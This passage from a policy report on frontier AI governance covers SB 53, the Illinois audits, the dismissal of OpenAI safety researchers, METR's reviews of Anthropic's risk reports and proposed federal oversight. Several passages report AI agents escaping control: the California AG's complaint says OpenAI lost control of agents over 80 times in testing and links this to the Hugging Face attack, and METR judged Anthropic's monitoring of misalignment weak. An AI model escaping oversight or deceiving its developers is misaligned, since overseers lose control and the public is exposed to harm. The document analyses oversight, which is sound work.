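Most of those injuries are everyday ones, such as falls and burns. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way, and a good record on small accidents can be misleading. BP's Texas City refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in March 2005. A survey of about a thousand of its workers, finished two months earlier, had found widespread fear of a fatal accident. The survey was a better warning than the injury rate, though one case can't show how often such surveys raise false alarms.

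Nuclear power is a closer comparison for frontier AI, because its regulators track precursors of serious accidents. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues compared staff surveys from nearly all US nuclear plants with measures of each plant's safety performance. Plants with better survey results tended to perform better in the same year, but the evidence about the following year was more tentative.

The number of problems staff report can be a misleading measure of a company's safety culture. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in hospital units and expected the best-run teams to make the fewest. Those teams recorded more errors, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to report them. A regulator that ranked AI companies by their number of internal safety reports might punish the most honest one. It would learn more from an anonymous survey asking staff whether they would report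 a serious fault, and from how quickly managers respond to such reports. Staff turnover is harder to interpret. Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August 2024, but safety researchers also leave for better offers.

### What "internal governance practices" requires

Under the ninth item in SB 53's framework list, a large developer must describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". "These processes" are the other items on the list, such as risk thresholds and weight security. The clause therefore covers whether the company carries out its own plan, but not whether the plan is good or who could stop a project that the plan allows.

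A company could probably satisfy the item with two sentences saying that a compliance manager checks every quarter whether teams have followed the framework and reports the results to the general counsel. The act doesn't require a board committee, a risk officer or anyone with the power to halt training. Under New York's requirement for detail, the company might have to explain what happens when the compliance manager finds a breach. If a company promises that its head of safety can stop a launch, that promise is as binding as anything else in the framework.

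Illinois's audit rules go slightly further. From 2028, an outside auditor must assess a developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", according to the bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly. A company may still give its safety chief no power, but the auditor will have to describe that.

The most specific duty concerning directors is in California's whistleblower chapter. A large developer must have an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on critical risks, and must share their reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company need not share it with that director. The board doesn't have to act on the reports, but its members would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't been told.

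US banking law is an example of a real governance standard. A bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets must have a board risk committee led by an independent director, and a chief risk officer who reports to both that committee and the chief executive. But such rules also need a supervisor who notices when a required post is empty. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022 and failed in March 2023.

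The EU Code of Practice is closer to the banking model. Signatories must define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it in each part of the business, who monitors it and who checks that the other three are doing their jobs. A company can give the oversight to a board committee and the monitoring to a senior executive who doesn't run research or products. It must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The Code sets no minimum for these resources and doesn't require that any of these people be able to halt a project. But the AI Office, unlike any official in California, can ask a company to justify the amount it provides.

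### How a company can change its promises

Because SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, the developer can drop a promise well before the public hears about it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to stop training when a model crosses a threshold. A model crosses it on 28 February, and managers delete the promise on 1 March. They can continue training that day and tell the public on 31 March. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty for any training on 28 February, when the promise was in force, but not for training in the month that followed.

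The act also sets no standard for the justification. "We now consider this measure commercially impractical" would be enough if true, but a false reason would break the ban on misleading statements. The AI Office sees changes sooner under the EU Code, because signatories must send it an updated framework within five business days of confirming the changes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, a new version dropped that unilateral commitment. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public reports on risk.

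Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would be less able to do useful safety research. It also said that tests had often been too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without government help.

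Critics replied that the commitment was supposed to withstand competition. A promise to stop offers no protection in a race if it lapses when rivals keep going. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in which the advocacy group ARI argues for federal standards, says that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented this.

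Anthropic's argument about how a lone pause would affect the world is serious, and the company's later delay of its next model shows that it will sometimes hold back without an agreement. But the company was free not to delay, so the delay doesn't replace the assurance lost by people who had relied on the old commitment, including employees who joined because of it.

Under SB 53, Anthropic could lawfully drop the pause commitment, and no official could reject its reasons. Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet the act. If the commitment was also part of that framework, the act's 30-day rule required Anthropic to publish the change and its reasons, which it did anyway for the voluntary policy. If the commitment appeared only in the voluntary policy, the rule didn't apply and Anthropic didn't have to explain the change to California.

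A legislature could make such promises harder to abandon without writing them itself. It could require a company to give 30 days' notice before a weaker framework takes effect, or to hold a recorded board vote. It could also forbid a company from relaxing a safeguard for a model that has already crossed the threshold for it. That rule would have stopped the hypothetical managers on 1 March, but it might also encourage companies to promise less at the start.

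### Protection for staff who report concerns

SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The report may concern a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but it doesn't have to be true.

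AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives an employee who sues over retaliation a considerable advantage. The employee only has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge considering a temporary order must weigh the dismissal's effect on colleagues who might otherwise speak up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. However, the act's civil penalties don't cover retaliation, so this protection depends largely on whether the employee is willing to go to court.

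Many people who might notice a danger aren't covered employees. For example, an engineer who maintains a training cluster might find that someone has turned off its alarms. If safety isn't part of the engineer's job, the engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected legal violations. Turning off the alarms would violate SB 53 if the company's framework promised to keep them on, but otherwise it might not break any law. The general law therefore protects fewer warnings from ordinary staff when a company's framework is vaguer.

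The act also leaves out contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded their removal from the bill. Frontier developers use contractors for security work and model testing, so some of the people best placed to find a fault have no protection under the act.

SB 53's ban on silencing staff also has limits. It forbids contracts that stop covered employees from talking to the people on its list, but not contracts that stop them from talking to journalists, academics or independent evaluators. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. Fortune reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that year, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI.

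The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original act protected employees, including contractors and subcontractors, and that the 2026 amendments removed these protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they were removed earlier, while the bill was still before the legislature. Their loss matters less because New York's general labour law is unusually broad. Since 2022 it has covered former employees and many individual contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

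Illinois copies California's definition of a covered employee but adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients an employee may tell. It also changed its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against someone who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. That provision doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may protect an employee who tells a newspaper.

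| | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell outside the company | Does a danger count if no law is broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff who work on critical risks | Attorney General, federal authorities | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| California, general law | All employees | Government agencies | Mostly no |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Public bodies, usually after telling a supervisor | Yes |
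| Illinois, SB 315 | Staff who work on critical risks | As in SB 53, plus the state emergency agency | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| Illinois, amended Whistleblower Act | Employees | Not specified | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Workers | Competent authorities | Yes, if the risk is systemic |

The EU Code treats non-retaliation as part of a healthy risk culture. Its other examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, keeping risk staff independent, rewarding them for accurate estimates, and telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. It also suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns. Researchers have measured roughly the same thing in other industries. A signatory makes these commitments to the AI Office, so an engineer in San Francisco couldn't sue over them. People who work under EU law have stronger rights, because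 the EU's whistleblowing directive covers contractors and former workers and sometimes protects those who go public after the authorities fail to act.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied mishandling information and said the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

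ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

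According to Constantin, OpenAI was later reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. On 29 October the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

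The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because neither side can easily prove what they said. A company has good reason to worry when staff with access to its secrets talk to outsiders without leaving a record, though an employee may also have good reason to keep a conversation private.

Whether SB 53 protected the researchers depends mainly on whom they told. METR and Redwood aren't on the act's list of recipients. OpenAI's invitation to METR doesn't change this, because METR's staff were neither the researchers' managers nor their colleagues. If the researchers were dismissed only for talking to these outsiders, the act doesn't protect them, even if everything they said concerned a real and serious danger.

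The answer could change if any of them had also warned a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, before losing their job. The letter to the safety committees doesn't count because it came after the dismissals. An earlier warning would count only if it concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. A complaint that OpenAI had broken a promise in its published framework would qualify, but a complaint that it was spending too little on safety research probably wouldn't.

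Whether they are covered employees also depends on their duties. Korbak's work with METR on the breach fits the definition well, and Balesni's work on monitoring fits it fairly well. Wang's status would depend on what her job involved. A court would also have to decide whether California's labour law applied to any of them who worked outside California.

If a researcher met all these conditions, the burden of proof could decide the case. OpenAI would have to show convincingly that it would have dismissed the researcher for the policy violation alone. Its treatment of other staff would be important evidence. The company's explanation would look strong if it had dismissed every employee it caught using disappearing messages with outsiders, but weak if ten engineers had done so and kept their jobs.

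*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, since staff can go to the Attorney General and companies must report some incidents. But it accurately describes the position of independent evaluators, because they depend on a company's staff for information and no US frontier law expressly protects staff who provide it.

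### Whether a law can change a culture

A common objection to all such rules is that culture can't be legislated. A statute can't make employees trust the anonymous channel it requires a company to set up. Managers can also comply on paper by running a yearly survey and showing a training video, while employees still know that asking certain questions would harm their careers. The weak link between survey scores and later accidents partly supports this objection, because a law that rewarded good scores would mostly raise scores rather than prevent accidents.

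Many of the reasons people keep quiet are concrete. Staff know how many people work on safety, who writes their appraisals and what happened to the last person who objected. A law can address each of these. It could require the head of risk to report to the board and allow only the board to dismiss that person. It could also extend the ban on retaliation to contractors. Neither duty would require changing the law's trigger.

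The US nuclear regulator already combines non-binding expectations about safety culture with binding rules. Its 2011 statement on safety culture sets out the expectations, such as that leaders show commitment to safety and staff feel free to raise concerns. The regulator can fine a plant that breaks its binding rule against retaliation. When inspectors find that workers are afraid to speak, it can send the operator a "chilling effect letter" and demand a plan to fix the problem. Aviation goes further by rewarding candour. A US pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

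General law can also reach a company's culture after that culture has caused harm. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed above safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

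The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. That choice is understandable because nothing in SB 53 forbids a reckless culture, whereas a nuisance claim lets the state ask a court to order changes to a dangerous activity. The state still has to prove its allegations, and it could bring this case only after an attack on another company. A duty to have an independent risk officer would apply before anyone was hurt.

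If a law protected employees who shared anything with any safety group, a thief could pose as a whistleblower, and companies would respond by telling their researchers less. The OpenAI case suggests a narrower rule that protects good-faith disclosures to an evaluator the company has engaged. Such evaluators normally sign confidentiality agreements, so the company's secrets would be about as safe as before. The rule would cover Korbak's conversations with METR, but not the Signal chats with Greenblatt.

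## Outside checks on the company as a whole

Employees can warn outsiders only about what they notice. Most evidence about company-wide risks is in access logs, records of what internal models did, staffing plans and meeting minutes, which outsiders can't see unless the company gives them access. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's will require a company to show these records to an independent examiner.

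### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, that section requires developers to follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal-use assessments and avoid false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported them all to the state. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, which is slightly broader than the text.

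The company chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no licence. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a consultancy that earns commissions on a developer's models could audit that developer. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which were developed for financial accounts and offer little guidance on tasks such as testing a company's monitoring of its AI agents.

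The company must provide all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of anything it has published with redactions. This covers documents and probably logs, but the act doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or access to working systems. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

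The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the company has "substantially complied". In it, the auditor must explain any material deviation, recommend improvements to the company's compliance processes, and assess its internal controls in detail. The auditor must also describe the audit's methods, the kind of information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". They might obtain the full version in a lawsuit, and the act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. The company may redact only for reasons such as trade secrets and security, not to avoid embarrassment, and must justify each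 redaction as far as it safely can. An official who has only the redacted copy can't easily tell when a company has used security as an excuse.

A company can face a civil penalty for skipping the audit, but not simply for receiving a critical report. Such a report could still give the Attorney General evidence that the company broke its framework, which carries a civil penalty.

### Following a plan and having a good one

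*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI, distinguishes compliance assurance from adequacy assurance. The first means checking whether a developer follows its published framework, and the second means checking whether the framework meets a minimum standard. The Illinois act sets no such standard, so its auditor has to check only compliance.

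Suppose an auditor visits a hypothetical company in 2028. The last column gives a judgement that the act doesn't ask the auditor to make.

| What the framework promises | What the auditor finds | Did the company comply? | Is the practice good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approve every copy of the model weights | One manager alone approved 40 of last year's 2,000 copies | No | No, although the rule is sound |
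| Managers limit access to training data "as appropriate" | 900 engineers can change the data without review | Probably | No |
| The company assesses an internal model when senior managers consider it necessary | They requested no assessment of a model that 2,000 engineers use daily | Probably | No |
| The head of safety can stop any launch | A new committee overruled the head of safety twice | No | No |

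The audit would reveal that approvals were missing and that the safety chief was overruled, which no test of a model could show. It would also give the company a reason to make vaguer promises next year, because an auditor can tell much more easily when a precise promise has been broken. Vaguer promises are the main way the audit could turn into box-ticking.

Even a compliance check depends on how thoroughly the auditor searches. A random sample of 50 of the 2,000 copying records has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 40 bad approvals, and a sample of 150 has about a 96% chance. The act sets no sample size, but the auditor must describe the method, so readers could at least judge whether the search was thorough.

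### What METR learned from Anthropic's private evidence

METR has done the most informative outside reviews so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. The review relies entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report.

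Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Greater capability in later models would remove the main reason for thinking the risk was low.

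After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An Illinois auditor might have seen the same examples and still found nothing to report. If a company promises only to monitor its agents, the auditor can confirm that it does so without judging how much the monitoring misses.

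METR's review was a fairly light one of a document that Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points of wording and method. But readers can put only limited trust in reviews that a company can veto, because they never learn about the ones it blocks.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on the private report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A company's duties may depend on whether a model has crossed such a threshold, so even a compliance auditor will sometimes need to make difficult scientific judgements.

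Outside reviewers can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents inside their companies. An auditor working for one developer would have no right to see how that developer's competitors handle the same problem.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in a few categories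 fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for this role. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if its staff had to be as independent as the law requires auditors to be. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence against outright capture, and the ban on vetoes removes one means of control. But Anthropic still grants access voluntarily, and METR can't order it to fix anything.

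### Too few people to do the checking

ARI finds no healthy market for independent verification today. Illinois will still require audits from January 2028, a year before California's registry of auditors is due. A large accountancy firm could meet Illinois's competence test by hiring a few specialists, probably from the developers or from the few organisations that already test the developers' models.

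Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. If each needed a team the size of METR's, which had six people, the country would need 30 to 60 people. Finding that many may be possible, but candidates must understand the technology, pass security checks and have no stake in the company. Many former employees of AI developers own shares in them. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than a civil servant.

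The field is small, and people move between policy research, government and AI companies. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, has one writer who has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53, and another who has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, now works at OpenAI. These moves don't show that their advice was biased, but they do mean that an auditor may hope to work soon for the company they are examining.

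A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who is too critical. ARI suggests paying verifiers through a fund that a regulator controls, capping the share of income a verifier may earn from any one developer, and rotating the teams. Illinois adopted none of these measures but could add them without changing what the audit covers.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one of these commitments as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

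Those standards could provide a measure of adequacy that the audited company didn't write alone, which the Illinois requirement lacks. The Accord also applies to whoever signs it, regardless of the computing power used for any model. A signatory would have an auditor a year before the Illinois requirement starts.

As of early December, however, the deadlines had not passed and the standards had not been published. The commitments are voluntary, and no statute penalises a company just for missing the dates. California might be able to penalise a large frontier developer for falsely claiming to have a qualified auditor for catastrophic risks, but it couldn't penalise one for openly withdrawing from the commitments.

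### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would go furthest in turning descriptions into standards. It keeps the 10^26 trigger but would direct a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. Representative Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, and it had not become law by early December.

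The bill drops the injury condition from two kinds of critical safety incident. Developers would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of a frontier model. In the earlier example of a foreign service that copies a company's weights, the company would have to tell the Commerce Department by 4 March 2027. The Hugging Face breach would also qualify much more easily, because prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI or hurt anyone. The theft of a training method would still not qualify. The clause on access is broad enough to cover an engineer who opens the wrong file.

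Two wording changes remove doubts about the state laws. The security item covers "nonpublic" weights, so it clearly includes a commercial model whose weights stay on the company's servers. The item on internal use omits the word "extensively", so it covers how a company decides whether to use a model internally at all.

The bill would define a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The laboratory in the earlier example, with $40 million in yearly revenue, would pass the revenue test with $120 million over three years. If it also spent $350 million a year on AI development, it would pass the spending test with $1.05 billion. It would then need a framework and a yearly compliance audit, neither of which SB 53 requires of it. The bill's audit requirement closely follows Illinois's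 but expressly gives the auditor access to staff and systems.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks, governance and monitoring are good enough, for internal use as well as releases. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could demand the full report and its supporting evidence. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or internal use.

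The bill treats a company's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weaker standard than it looks. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the company's precautions count as adequate. The company might be able to cut the chance to 0.1% for $10 million, which would reduce the expected damage by $9 billion, but the bill wouldn't require it to. A rule requiring companies to take every precaution worth its cost would work better.

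The company must also answer the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill doesn't expressly penalise it for rejecting them. Later regulations could make the recommendations binding. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed wilful misconduct. ARI accepts that some protection may help a new market to form, but opposes it wherever public safety depends on the private examination. That objection seems right for the bill's verifiers, since the government wouldn't routinely repeat their work.

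The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. The successor model that needs only 8 × 10^25 operations would therefore remain outside the definition of a frontier model, however capable it was.

### A body modelled on FINRA

Stockbrokers in the United States answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves the rules and hears appeals. Thomas reports that Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a similar body for frontier AI in the summer of 2026, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version for the White House. Congress had not created one by early December.

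Thomas would keep the 10^26 trigger for membership, but the body's examiners would audit a developer's practices from data selection to monitoring after release. Models used only inside a company would also have to pass safety tests. Each company would name safety officers, who could need a licence from the body and would be able to contact its board directly. This could improve governance, because an officer with professional standing outside the company has less to lose by objecting to the chief executive.

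An industry body could also move faster than an ordinary agency and pay enough to attract engineers. The danger is that the industry would control it. Thomas proposes a board with more independent members than industry members (FINRA has 12 and 10), and a government supervisor that could impose a rule if the body failed to write an adequate one. However, new independent members would need support from a majority of the industry members. This would keep out people the companies don't respect, but it would also let the companies block a critic they feared.

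The Cato Institute notes that the Constitution bars Congress from giving private organisations coercive power without close government control. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Government control tight enough to satisfy the courts may bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

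Cato would instead create several private bodies, each specialising in one danger and answering to an existing agency. A cybersecurity body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a biological one to the Department of Health and Human Services. Dividing the work this way makes sense for testing what models can do, but less so for company-wide risks. If a company lets its product chief overrule its safety chief, both cyber and biological risks grow, and each body might leave the problem to the other. One examiner would still have to review the company's management as a whole.

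### Supervisors who stay

An annual audit can miss problems that arise between visits. In the earlier example, a March update made a company's monitoring software skip a fifth of what its AI agents did. An auditor who finished in January would have found the software working, but a supervisor who received daily totals of monitored actions might have noticed the drop within a week and asked about it.

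US bank supervision works roughly this way. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These staff read the banks' daily and weekly internal reports, met managers regularly and could demand further documents. They mostly checked how a bank managed its risks, and examined the underlying data when something looked wrong. The right to information and a team that knows the company matter more than being on site, since nuclear inspectors have offices at the plants but British bank supervisors mostly work elsewhere.

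ARI proposes that the federal government form such a team for AI developers and also test their models. It argues that the two activities expose different failures. A test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company has not responded, while an examination of the company can show that it never ran the test. As of early December, no US law provided for resident supervisors at AI developers.

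Twenty supervisors at each of six companies, at $1 million each, would cost $120 million a year. Each company's share would be $20 million, or 2% of a $1 billion research budget, so cost is a weak objection. Regulatory capture is a stronger one, because supervisors who spend years with the same managers may come to share their views or want a job with them, and much of the supervisors' work is secret. Banking regulators try to limit capture by rotating staff, making them wait before they can join a bank they supervised, and examining the same issue at several banks at once. But rotation loses some of the detailed knowledge that makes resident supervisors useful.

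Outside examiners gain inside access, so each one could steal or leak secrets. A regulator with notes from every frontier developer might be a more attractive target than any one of them. Illinois allows access to sensitive material to be restricted to company premises, which reduces the risk, but a company could use such limits to hinder an examiner. The FRONTIER Act handles this better for its licensed verifiers, because it requires companies to tailor their restrictions narrowly and verifiers to report any serious limit on access.

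### What New York and California could do now

New York's act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules on further reporting. The office could ask developers for a short notice when staff begin to rely on a new internal model, or when someone steals model weights without hurting anyone. Either rule would give the state information that developers don't currently have to report, without another statute.

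A developer might argue in court that the legislature chose the injury condition deliberately and that the office can't undo it. New York's highest court has limited what agencies may do without clear authority, and in 2014 it struck down New York City's ban on large sugary drinks for this reason. A rule that created a separate theft notice would be easier to defend than one that redefined a critical safety incident, because the act gives the office a role in reporting but fixes that definition. A rule that set a minimum level of security would be harder to defend.

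California's Department of Technology has less scope to recommend changes, because its yearly review concerns only who and what the law covers. It could recommend treating a rich laboratory with few customers as a large frontier developer, which would make the laboratory subject to the framework duty and the civil penalties. The review doesn't cover critical safety incidents or what a framework must achieve. Illinois's emergency management agency may recommend changes to any part of the state's act, but its first report isn't due until 2029.

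How California applies its existing duties also matters. Ziosi and colleagues list several early choices for the state, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. They also want the state to strengthen organisations that can verify companies' claims. If officials accept a two-sentence description of internal governance in the first frameworks, companies will have little reason to write more in later ones. The Attorney General could instead challenge a description too thin to explain the company's approach. A court would then have to decide how much detail the act requires, which would determine how much an outside auditor could check.
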